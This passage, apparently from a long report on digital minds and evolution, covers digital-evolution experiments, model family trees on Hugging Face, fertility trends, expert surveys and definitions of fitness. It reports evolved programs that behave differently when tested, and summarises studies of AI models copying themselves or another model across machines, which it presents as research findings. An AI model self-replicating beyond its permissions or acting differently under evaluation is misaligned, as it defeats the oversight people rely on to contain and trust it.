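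Another version of the experiment used one long strip of memory, and the computer started running code at random points along it. The self-copiers that evolved usually had a long stretch of useless code in front of a short working part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this padding acts as protection, because starting in the middle of the working part generally causes an error. The padding also leaves room for fewer copies, so these programs traded some copying efficiency for reliability, much as programs in Avida did.

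Self-copying programs don't always arise where they are possible. In a language called SUBLEQ, none appeared even after billions of steps, although hand-written ones quickly took over when the researchers added them. The shortest one the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, but even in a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, none arose by chance.

### Copying and doing something useful

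AI systems have to be useful to somebody, or nobody will pay to run them. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a similar requirement in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine language of a real processor, the Z80. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. The formulas ranged from simple to hard.

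The computer tested programs on three inputs. A program that passed had a 100% chance of meeting a partner in that round, minus a deduction for slowness, while one that failed had a 30% chance. To reproduce, the program then had to overwrite its partner with its own code. A program that solved its formula but could not copy itself would eventually disappear.

The earliest successful self-copiers used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, so the population could solve fewer formulas. Later a more compact type took over that copied itself with a few bytes and left the rest free, and the number of solved formulas rose again.

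The compact type also survived mutations better. It took over even when Cicala and colleagues removed the reward for solving formulas, though more slowly. When they removed the instruction this type relied on, another fairly compact type evolved in its place. The new type took over consistently when solving formulas was rewarded, but without the reward its takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

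For a while, programs that copied well crowded out useful ones, which returned only once copying took up less space. In another experiment, Cicala and colleagues had the computer do the copying, so the programs needed no copying code, and these populations solved more of the hard formulas. People also copy today's AI systems, as in the breeder scenario, so the models can use all their capacity for their work. A lineage that had to find its own hardware and start its own instances would have less capacity left for serving customers.

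The programs also adapted to the test. When slow calculation reduced the chance of a meeting, many evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs behaved differently during tests and meetings by checking a storage location that usually held a non-zero number during tests and always held zero during meetings. They stopped early if the number was not zero and otherwise ran their copying code. Selection produced this difference in behaviour even though 32-byte programs are too simple to intend to deceive.

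Connections between the groups mattered more than their size. When 5% of meetings were with programs drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy formulas spread to groups with harder ones, where evolution could build on them. Completely separate groups solved only the simplest formulas. Cicala and colleagues also gave single formulas to isolated populations 32 times as large, but these did far worse than the connected groups because the extra programs did not make up for the lack of a useful starting point.

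### Why these programs are not minds

Thirty-two bytes hold as much as 32 letters of text. The programs in these worlds are not digital minds, because none does the work of a mind. They have no internal model of their surroundings, and they learn during their lives only in the loose sense that their code may change. Ray said that his programs did no useful work. The most capable ones in the Cicala experiment calculated short formulas, which a pocket calculator can do.

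Programs in these worlds evolved to act as parasites, cheat and behave differently when tested, all without intending to. A population of AI systems might come to do the same even if none of them planned it. But tiny programs cannot bargain, make laws or decide to have fewer descendants, while humans can and some AI systems might learn to.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

Anyone with the weights of an AI model can copy it. In 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether models could copy themselves, using two that were weaker than the best commercial models of the time. Delfi's *Tehisintellekt suudab nüüd ennast kloonida. Eksperdid on mures* (roughly, "AI can now clone itself. Experts are worried") reports that, over ten trials, a model from Meta produced a working copy 50% of the time and one from Alibaba 90%. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given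 them control of a computer, according to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!* ("AI can duplicate itself!"). In one attempt a model restarted the machine to fix a problem and switched itself off by doing so.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-copying into many smaller tasks. The best models of the time passed many of the tasks, but the institute did not think these models posed a credible threat of copying themselves in the real world.

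Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published newer results on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security measures. Anthropic predicted that small models would be able to copy themselves without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

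In another experiment, on a controlled virtual network, an AI model copied a different model, rather than itself, to all eight available machines in four out of five runs, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* (roughly, "AI could end up copying itself").

Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an experiment in which instances of one small model, all with the same weights, could read notes left by earlier instances. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. This is some evidence that AI lineages could adapt by passing on what they learn, without waiting for random copying errors.

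Anthropic expects a population of self-copying models to double about once a day at first, though whether it kept growing would depend on how quickly defenders deleted the copies.

Outside experts disagreed about how worrying the results were. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He did not think running a small model on cheap televisions was a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a system that could improvise and had no central service to shut down might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to study the possibility but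 warned against treating it as a prediction. Bonifacic's *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (2026), published on the technology site Engadget, described the threat as less novel than it seems.

Martin's criticism fits the published results, since a model that can do most of the steps may still produce no working copies. But it is less reassuring about the next few years. Every step in self-copying must succeed, so steady improvement at each one can quite suddenly turn frequent failure into frequent success. With ten independent steps, a model that succeeds at each 80% of the time completes the chain in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%.

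### What the experiments leave out

Tierra's memory was uniform, and its programs received processor time automatically. They did not have to earn money, find electricity or replace broken machines, the areas in which humans and digital minds compete in the economic models. The AI tests were more realistic but much shorter. They measured whether a model could copy itself in a prepared setting, not whether a lineage could support itself for years while people tried to remove it.

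The researchers also set the rules that determined the winners. Ray chose how to divide processor time, Wilke and colleagues set the mutation rates, and Cicala and colleagues decided how much a correct answer was worth. Different choices could reverse a contest's result or change how quickly it ended. Ray had also designed his language for evolution and did not know which of its features were essential. The experiments are therefore better evidence that something can happen, such as a slow copier beating a fast one, than of how often it would happen among AI systems.

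None of these experiments included a human population. A closer test would need a group that reproduces slowly but owns the computer, decides who can use it and can switch it off. In the software worlds, only the experimenters had those powers, and they were not competing with the programs.

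## Evidence from AI systems in use, human birth rates and expert forecasts

Outside the laboratory, people own the computers and decide what runs on them. A company that sells access to an AI model runs more copies of it when customer demand rises and fewer when it falls. If the weights are public, other developers can download the model, adapt it and publish the result. Companies retire a model when a newer one does the same work better or more cheaply.

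The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argues in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that AI models already meet the conditions for evolution. So far people do most of the selecting, as in the breeder scenario, and some of their choices leave public records.

### Family trees of AI models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered information on all 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face website, the largest public collection of AI models. They traced descent through tags that developers use to name a new model's parent. The new model may be a fine-tuned version (the parent with further training), a quantised version (the parent compressed to run on less hardware), an adapter or a merger of several parents.

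One family began with an IBM language model and grew to 147 models over five generations. The original had eighteen children, thirteen quantised and five fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one had many more than the other.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing models' metadata, which records such things as a model's licence, languages and task. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent, the opposite of what random copying errors would produce.

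For example, suppose a parent's record has 100 entries, and ten of them change at random in each child. Parent and child still share 90 entries, but two siblings share only about 81 because their changes differ. If every child instead has the same eight changes and two of its own, parent and child still share 90, but siblings share about 96. Developers who adapt a model seem to make many of the same changes as each other, as in the second case.

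Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and that the lists drift towards English. Their documentation is about half as long, and about 30% have documentation labelled as automatically generated. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 cases of inheritance, usually from one with commercial or other restrictions to a more permissive one, even where this may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some developers may also fill in a familiar licence without checking. Either way, the first developer's conditions don't reliably carry over to later generations of models, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control open models through their licences.

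The study gives good evidence of variation and inheritance, but much weaker evidence of natural selection. In the Price equation, a change that developers make to most child models falls under the transmission term. Selection would require models with a certain trait to leave more descendants because of it. The family trees show that some models leave far more descendants than others, but a famous name or an early release could explain that as well as an inherited trait could.

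Laufer and colleagues also took the traits from what developers wrote about their models and did not compare the weights. A model's licence can change without affecting anything the model does. The trees also don't show how much people use each model. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, had the most children, but the most downloaded model was a small one that detects explicit pictures. The trees leave out models that companies keep private, including many of the most capable.

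### Running instances and retired models

A family tree shows types of model, but most of the economic argument concerns running copies, and companies rarely publish how many they run. Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, accepts that individual AI systems may be impossible to count, but compares their present number to "tens of millions of geniuses" and expects it to reach billions. He uses the phrase to convey how much work AI systems can do, not as a measurement. One of the few specific counts is the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, but it covers only one company's agents in one test.

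User numbers give a rough idea of scale. Caviola and Saad cite OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025. If each spent half an hour a week with it (an invented figure), about 1.2 million people would have been using it at an average moment. That isn't a count of instances, because one copy of the weights loaded into memory can answer many people at once, a user reading an answer keeps no processor busy, and automated agents can run for hours with no user present.

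Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, and that November it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude 3 Sonnet should therefore still be in storage, although customers can no longer run it.

Rising use of AI is evidence that people want more AI work done, and it fits Hanson's expectation that people will keep adding copies as long as the copies pay for themselves. It is weak evidence of what AI systems would do if they paid for their own hardware.

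### Why people have fewer children than they could

Current AI systems multiply because people want more of them, so they need no desire to reproduce. Humans have to want children, or at least something that leads to children. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and a woman would donate eggs. Hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra children alive.

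Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that natural selection shaped human motives in conditions that no longer exist. A desire for sex and a fondness for babies used to lead to many children. With contraception, people can satisfy both and have one child or none. If technology and society stayed the same for long enough, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. A culture that favours large families might spread sooner than these traits.

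Birth rates are now low in most of the world. The main exceptions Cowen names are Israel and sub-Saharan Africa. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The Washington Stand, a Christian advocacy outlet, gives a rate of 1.57 for the United States in 2025. Point.md's *Люди стали реже встречаться и вступать в романтические отношения* (roughly, "People are meeting and starting relationships less often") reports that the world average fell below 2.1 in 2023, though the United Nations puts the average slightly higher.

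A birth rate can be turned into a rough growth rate. If women have b children on average and a generation lasts 30 years, then in the long run, without migration,

r ≈ ln(b / 2.1) / 30

At 1.57 births per woman, the growth rate r is about −1% a year, and the population halves in roughly 70 years. World population is still rising because past growth left many people of childbearing age. But Geruso and Spears (2023) write that population scientists expect it to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today, and that the fall may be fast. Geruso and Spears worry that a very small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

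The Hutterites, a Christian group who oppose birth control, show how fast humans can multiply. Bostrom cites a 1953 study in which the average Hutterite woman had nine children. By the same formula, a group with that birth rate grows by almost 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. If it could sustain that rate and all its children stayed in the group, 50,000 people would have eight billion descendants in about 250 years. By comparison, AI computing capacity that grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, doubles in about nine months.

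Low birth rates also violate the Lotka–Volterra equations' assumption that humans multiply whenever they have room. With fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the human growth rate r_H is negative, so the human population shrinks even if digital minds take no resources from people. A falling human share of the total population would therefore be poor evidence that digital minds were crowding people out.

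It also would not show that people were becoming poorer or weaker. Cowen expects the financial returns to being human to rise as humans become scarcer relative to AI systems. He thinks people will still be needed for awkward physical work and for jobs that depend on charisma, such as politics and entertainment. Hanson's growth model suggests that this would last only until AI could do the same jobs.

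### Whether human fertility will recover

Low birth rates might not last if people who want many children pass that desire on. Collins and Page (2018) include this effect in their population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. The United Nations assumes that fertility in countries where families are already small will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let it rise. They explain in their abstract, which Kling quotes, that children from large families make up more of the next generation and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children.

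The calculation uses the breeder's equation, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*:

change in the average per generation = h² · S

Here h² is heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. S is the parents' average for the trait, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everyone.

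Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three quarters of the next generation come from the larger families, so the average child's mother had 2.5 children. S is therefore 2.5 minus 2, or 0.5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would have 2.15 children on average.

Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* reports that Collins and Page assume a fertility heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years. In their projection, world fertility starts rising again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, enough for the population to grow slowly. Without heritability, the projected figure for 2100 is 1.82, and the population would shrink.

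The result holds only if fertility has nearly stopped falling for other reasons. Hanson mentions warnings in other papers that, leaving heritability aside, fertility could drop far below replacement. In the example above, if work, housing costs or social habits lowered everyone's fertility by 0.3 over the same generation, the average would fall to 1.85 despite selection. Children from large families have always been overrepresented in the next generation, yet fertility in rich countries has fallen a long way, so other causes have been stronger than inheritance so far.

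Inheritance also cannot reverse a population's decline unless some group averages more than about 2.1 children per woman and enough of its children keep its habits. The Hutterites show that such groups can exist, but how many of their descendants will want large families depends on culture as much as genes.

Even if Collins and Page are right, the human population would recover slowly compared with how fast software can multiply. At 2.21 births per woman, it would take about 400 years to double. Heritable fertility therefore matters a good deal to whether humans die out from having too few children, but it would do very little to help them keep pace with digital minds in numbers.

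### AI companions and births

AI systems might also affect human reproduction directly, by taking the place of partners. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks considers this possibility among the ways AI could alter human evolution. He describes "artificial intimacy", technologies that imitate friendship and love. People respond to a virtual friend as if it had feelings. He suggests that their descendants might become more wary of anyone they meet through a screen, or less lonely without human company and so more solitary.

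Brooks says such predictions involve "considerable speculation", and the SciTechDaily article on his 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* contains no data on births. The article reports that he expects the effects on human evolution to be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives and culture.

AI companions could lower the birth rate within a few years, without any evolutionary change, if enough people preferred them to human partners. Evolution would play a role only if some people had an inherited tendency to resist companions. Those people would then have more children, and resistance would gradually spread. Brooks suggests that social media could similarly make the ability to ignore material designed to provoke anger more common.

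Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that by late 2025 roughly one in five American adults had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. That figure can include people who tried it once out of curiosity, and it doesn't show whether any of the users would otherwise have had a child.

The nearest thing to causal evidence concerns mobile internet, a technology older than chatbots. Point.md describes a study by economists at the University of Cincinnati, who compared teenage birth rates in different parts of the United States and Britain as 4G networks arrived. Teenage births fell faster once an area had 4G, and the economists concluded that teenagers were spending more time online and less time together. But teenagers who delay having children may still have them later, so the study cannot show how many children people will have over their lives. It also didn't examine chatbots, on which Point.md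 says there is still too little research.

Point.md also cites a 2025 study in *Nature*, which found that mothers in most rich countries have about as many children as mothers did decades ago. Much of the recent fall in birth rates comes from fewer women becoming mothers. If so, anything that stops couples from forming could lower birth rates a great deal. A birth rate of 1.6 children per woman would fall to 1.52 if AI companions led 5% of women to have no children when they would otherwise have had the average number. Nobody has measured an effect of that size, and birth rates were falling long before chatbots could converse.

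The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* predicts that AI will lower birth rates, mostly by analogy with contraception, television and smartphones, but acknowledges that "the jury is still out". Governments may act before there is clear evidence. Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reports new Chinese rules against emotional dependence on chatbots, which the headline links to the country's low birth rate. The rules suggest official concern, and researchers might eventually be able to compare births before and after them.

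### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked their 67 respondents for probabilities about the future. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people who work on AI research or policy, 20 academics such as philosophers and cognitive scientists, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

In the survey, a system counted as a digital mind only if it was conscious and could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100, and a 73% chance that one would ever exist.

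Caviola and Saad then asked how quickly digital minds would multiply, telling everyone to assume that the first would be an AI system created by 2040. They measured growth by "welfare capacity", or capacity to be benefited or harmed, rather than by the number of minds, and asked how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Welfare capacity equal to that of | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
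|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

If the medians are treated as a single path, they imply thousandfold growth in the second year, about tenfold growth a year for the next three years, and about fourfold growth a year after that. Respondents explained the fast start by saying that by the time anyone can create one digital mind, there may be enough hardware to run a great many, including machines that developers had been using for training. The mean times are much longer than the medians because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or millennia.

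At least one respondent checked the trillion figure by estimating the hardware it would require. If a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, which the respondent put at 10¹⁵ operations per second, a trillion of them need 10²⁷. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million H100s, a widely used chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. On these assumptions, they could have run about 15 million such minds if they had done nothing else. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach a trillion minds in about 12 years, so the ten-year median is not absurd. But people would have to devote nearly all the chips to digital minds and keep finding power for them. Estimates of how much a brain computes also differ by orders of magnitude.

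Some respondents thought digital minds might copy themselves if people let them, while others expected low demand, government limits on production or energy shortages to limit growth. Most expected companies to lead production in the first decade, so people would choose what to copy, at least at first.

The survey's main weakness is its sample, which Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and their own contacts. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that the overall median depends heavily on whom the researchers invited.

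Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the median year by which conscious AI would be as likely as not. This makes the estimate of 50% by 2050 from their own survey look less like a product of their sample. Neither group has any record of predicting when a machine becomes conscious, though, so both could be wrong. The growth forecasts have less support. They assumed a first digital mind by 2040, which probably made them faster, because a digital mind that arrives that early is likely to be fairly easy to make.

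AI may start competing with humans before it is conscious. Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that the first digital mind, as their survey defined it, would come before AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable work. The median answer was 27.5%, so most respondents thought the AI that could do nearly every human job was more likely to come first.

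## What reproductive fitness measures, and the alternatives

Researchers measure the success of digital minds in different ways. Caviola and Saad asked about welfare capacity, Ray counted programs in memory, and Korinek followed wages and resources. A biologist would probably start with reproductive fitness. But biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about what fitness is, and some of their disagreements matter more for digital minds, which are easy to copy.

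### Actual and expected offspring

The simplest account equates an individual's fitness with the number of offspring it actually has. This measure is easy to apply to anything that leaves records, but it does not distinguish fitness from luck. Suppose two identical instances of a digital mind run on servers in different cities. A flood destroys one server, and the owner makes a thousand copies of the surviving instance. By offspring count, the survivor was much fitter, even though the two programs were identical.

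In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, or probabilistic tendency. A fair coin can land tails five times in a row and still have an even chance of landing heads, and a fit organism can likewise die without offspring. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains in *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) that fitness is usually calculated by multiplying an organism's chance of surviving to adulthood by its expected number of offspring if it does. By this measure, an animal with a trait that makes it very hardy but sterile has a fitness of zero.

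The propensity account handles luck well, since the two instances in the example had the same prospects before the flood. But it has trouble with parentage. Companies usually start new instances from the stored weights, so a running instance has no offspring, whether it does superb work or fails at everything. The weights file has all the offspring, but it does no work, good or bad, until someone runs it.

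Sober points out that evolutionary biologists mostly assign fitness to traits and have little interest in the fitness of individual organisms. A trait's fitness is the average fitness of the individuals that have it. One can similarly assign fitness to a version of a model by estimating how many instances of it people will run next year. This is workable, but it measures the fitness of the version rather than of any particular mind.

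Looking one generation ahead may not be enough either. Sober compares a mother of five sons and five daughters with a mother of ten daughters. Both have ten children, but if males are scarce, the mother with sons can expect more grandchildren. Similarly, a developer might run only a few hundred instances of an AI model that does research, then use their work to build a successor that runs as millions of instances.

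### Reproduction or growth?

Godfrey-Smith discusses what counts as reproduction in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He calls viruses scaffolded reproducers because they need a cell's machinery to reproduce, whereas a bacterium divides using its own. Digital minds are also scaffolded reproducers, since they need an operating system to copy their files and people to keep the computers running. Influenza shows that scaffolded reproduction can be very effective, but it depends on access to the scaffold, and a company controls that access for most AI systems.

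Reproduction can also be hard to tell apart from growth. Many organisms begin as a seed or a fertilised egg, and this bottleneck makes it fairly clear where one generation ends and the next begins. Software has no such stage. When a company moves a chatbot from ten machines to twenty, one could say that the chatbot has had ten offspring or that it has grown.

In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that it hardly matters whether we count a plant as one individual or many. He compared two grass seedlings that each spread across a field by sending out new shoots. The first plant's shoots stay connected, while the second's separate. Standard theory would call the second plant far fitter because it has become many individuals, but Van Valen saw "no more than a trivial biological difference" between the two.

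Botanists often count clonal plants in two ways. A ramet is a single stem, and a genet is everything that grew from one seed. A quaking aspen (*Populus tremuloides*) can have many genetically identical stems on one root system. *Establishment, persistence, and growth of aspen (Populus tremuloides) seedlings* explains that new plants very rarely grow from seed in the Rocky Mountains, where most clones probably started hundreds or thousands of years ago. Mock, Rowe and colleagues (2008) note in *Clonal dynamics in western North American aspen (Populus tremuloides)* that a genet can last much longer than its ramets. Instances of a digital mind are something like stems, and a copy lineage is something like a clone, except that the instances can be on different continents and can change what they have learned.

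### The counting problem

Even with full records, we could count digital minds in several ways. Suppose a company has one copy lineage with two versions, an original model and a fine-tuned one. In one day the company starts 10,000 instances, each of which runs for six minutes and works ten times as fast as a person.

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Lineages | 1 |
| Versions of the weights | 2 |
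| Instances started during the day | 10,000 |
| Instances running at an average moment | about 42 |
| Running time | 1,000 hours |
| Subjective time | 10,000 hours |

Subjective time is running time multiplied by speed. It indicates how much thinking a system does, whether or not the system is conscious. If it is conscious, the total for one day is also roughly how long that day would seem to all its instances together. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life, since a fast mind could fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. Hanson expects the history of an upload era to be written from the fast uploads' point of view.

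Pausing every instance would cut the running population to zero without changing the number of lineages or versions. A paused instance that has learned nothing is easy to replace, but deleting one with six months of memories stored nowhere else destroys something that a fresh copy of the weights can't restore. Counting deaths would therefore require knowing what each instance remembered.

Hanson suggests that people might eventually learn to merge distinct copies of an upload. Suppose that a hundred copies each spend a month learning a different trade, and that someone then combines them into one mind with all hundred skills. The population has fallen by 99%, which is a severe loss of fitness if we measure it by counting offspring, but the lineage may have lost very little and is now far more capable. The merged mind also has a hundred parents, so its ancestry is no longer a simple branching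 tree.

Running digital minds faster can reduce their number without reducing the total amount of thinking. Faster minds need more hardware, so machines that run 1,000 copies at human speed might run only 100 at ten times that speed. The number of copies would fall by 90%, but total subjective time would stay the same.

Some systems may have no clear boundaries. Bostrom imagines uploads that stop doing their own arithmetic and buy time on a specialised arithmetic module, then later hire modules to handle language and make decisions about their lives. If a thousand uploads share the same few modules, it isn't obvious whether there are a thousand minds, a handful, or none in the usual sense.

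Courts and businesses would have to decide how to treat copies of a mind before philosophers agreed on an answer. Hanson asks which copies should be punished for a crime that one of them committed, and suggests that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. A lender might refuse credit to an upload because another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or might lend to the family as a whole. Such a lender would reasonably count lineages, while an employer paying by the hour would reasonably count running time.

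### Average growth and typical growth

Even when it is clear what to count, expected numbers can be a bad guide to growth over many years. Consider a lineage of identical copies that, each year, either triples or falls to a tenth of its size, with equal odds. Its average yearly factor is

(3 + 0.1) / 2 = 1.55

which looks like growth of 55% a year. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. That is the same as two years at √0.3, or about 0.55 a year, so the lineage typically loses almost half its members every year.

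If the lineage starts with a million copies, the expected number after ten years is about 80 million. With five good years and five bad ones, it ends with 2,430. It needs at least seven good years to end up larger than it began, and the chance of this is about 17%. More than 70% of the expected 80 million comes from the case where all ten years are good, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Over a long enough period, the lineage is almost sure to dwindle away.

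The typical factor is called the geometric mean. Sober takes a milder example from a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Cohen, in which a population has a 90% chance each year of growing by 10% and a 10% chance of falling to 30% of its size. Its expected size rises by 2% a year, but its typical size falls by about 3% a year, and it is virtually certain to go extinct.

These results depend on every member having good and bad years at the same time. If each of the million copies had good and bad years independently, their results would average out, and the lineage would grow by very close to 55% every year. Partial independence helps too. The next figures assume that someone divides the lineage into equal groups at the start of each year, and that each group then independently triples or falls to a tenth of its size.

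| Independent groups | Typical yearly factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.28 |
| Very many | 1.55 |

Sober uses this difference to argue that fitness cannot always be the expected number of offspring. In one example, a population starts with two individuals of a steady type, which always have two offspring each, and two of a variable type, which have either one or three. Both types average two. If the variable individuals both have one or both have three, their type's expected share of the next generation falls from 50% to about 47%. If their offspring numbers are independent, it falls only to about 48%. In a large population, the drop almost disappears when the numbers are independent but remains when all the variable individuals have the same number.

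Sober also doubts that fitness is always a propensity of the organism itself, a conclusion some philosophers reject. He reasons that the penalty for separate luck depends on the size of the population, so an organism's fitness would depend on how many others exist, even if it never met them. This dependence makes little practical difference for large populations of digital minds, but shared luck could matter a great deal.

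Identical copies are especially likely to succeed or fail together, because they have the same faults and because people may respond to a problem with one by rejecting them all. A court order against a model can stop every instance in the country, and customers who catch one copy inventing legal cases may stop trusting the rest. Humans vary far more, so a disease or a bad idea seldom affects everybody equally. A lineage could spread its risk by keeping several versions, as Lo and Zhao's best lineage does by keeping some members who act differently from the majority. But versions trained on similar data might still share many faults.

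Software can also recover in a way that animals can't. If a fault forces the owner to stop 90% of instances, the owner can fix it and restart them the next day. The losses multiply over the years only if they have lasting effects, as when the lineage loses money, machines or customers. So for digital minds, the calculation may apply better to wealth than to the number of instances.

### Hanson's reckless copiers

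Hanson reached a similar view by asking what limits copying. Uploads have to buy their copies. He expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on all their investments, including new copies, new skills and leisure. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves fall behind. Those who "go wild in copying" because they like having many copies of themselves become more numerous at first, but eventually have less wealth and a smaller population than their rivals.

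An invented example shows how both can happen. Two lineages each have $12 million in savings and 1,000 good jobs that pay $12,000 a year. Running a copy costs $10,000 a year, and a copy without a good job can earn only $8,000. The careful lineage runs only copies with good jobs. It spends its profit on finding and training for more good jobs, at $10,000 each, so it grows by 20% a year. The reckless lineage starts with 4,000 copies and loses $4 million a year. After three years its savings are gone, and the profit from its 1,000 good jobs can support only 1,000 copies without good jobs.

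| Years passed | Reckless copies | Reckless savings | Careful copies | Careful savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | $12 million | 1,000 | $12 million |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,728 | $12 million |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,074 | $12 million |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 6,192 | $12 million |

Someone who measured fitness by the number of copies during the first three years would pick the wrong winner.

Selection would also shape how lineages treat risk. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that it would favour values that are roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods. To a mind with such values, losing nine tenths of its wealth is as bad as multiplying its wealth by ten is good. Each year, it would refuse to stake everything on a gamble that is equally likely to triple the stake or cut it to a tenth, but would stake a part. If it stakes 30% of its wealth each year and keeps the rest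 in cash, its wealth is multiplied by either 1.6 or 0.73, and typically grows by about 8% a year.

This fits Hanson's expectation that successful uploads will care little about losing a single copy. A lineage can survive losing many copies in separate ventures as long as it doesn't risk all of them on the same outcome.

Hanson's argument assumes that a lineage keeps its own profits and bears its own losses. But a company that wants more users might run millions of instances at a loss for years, at investors' expense. Hanson also assumes that being numerous for a while brings no lasting advantage. But if each copy had a vote, the reckless lineage could use its three years in the lead to pass a law taxing the careful one.

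### Persistence

Some successful organisms barely reproduce. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard starts from a broader idea called ecological fitness, which biologists had rarely been able to measure except through reproductive success. He proposes comparing how long lineages persist instead, and draws on clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems.

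Trembling aspen is a good case for his view. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, found that the tree's male sexual fitness declines significantly as a clone gets older. A clone can therefore survive for centuries while becoming worse at fathering seeds. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, gives further examples of things that persist without clear reproduction or inheritance at the relevant level, including tumours and microbial communities.

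An institution run by digital minds might keep its goals for a million years without ever reproducing. A count of offspring would give it a fitness of zero even if it governed everything, so persistence would be a natural way to judge it.

But digital storage makes persistence too easy. A file can survive as long as somebody keeps copying it to new disks, without being tested by any environment. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its retired models could make them some of the most persistent AI systems, even if no customer ever uses them again. We could count only active systems, but then it would be unclear how to treat a lineage that someone pauses for a century and restarts unchanged.

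If a developer retrains a model every year until every weight has changed, the model's lineage has persisted as a family does, but the original mind may be gone. Tracking lineages is enough to predict which company's models will be common, but determining whether a particular upload has survived requires a stricter test.

Persistence also explains less than reproductive fitness does about how complex abilities arise. Selection can favor things that last, but it can't act within a population of one, which has no competing members. Such a population also lacks the new variants that reproduction brings, though training and redesign can make up for some of this in a digital mind.

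### Control of energy

Van Valen wanted to measure fitness by energy instead of by counting individuals. He pointed out that a group of animals might evolve larger bodies, outcompete every other group in its habitat, and still end up with fewer individuals than before. The group would control more of the energy that passes through the food chain, which he thought mattered more than its number of individuals. In *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, he repeated that defining fitness by number of offspring has serious disadvantages.

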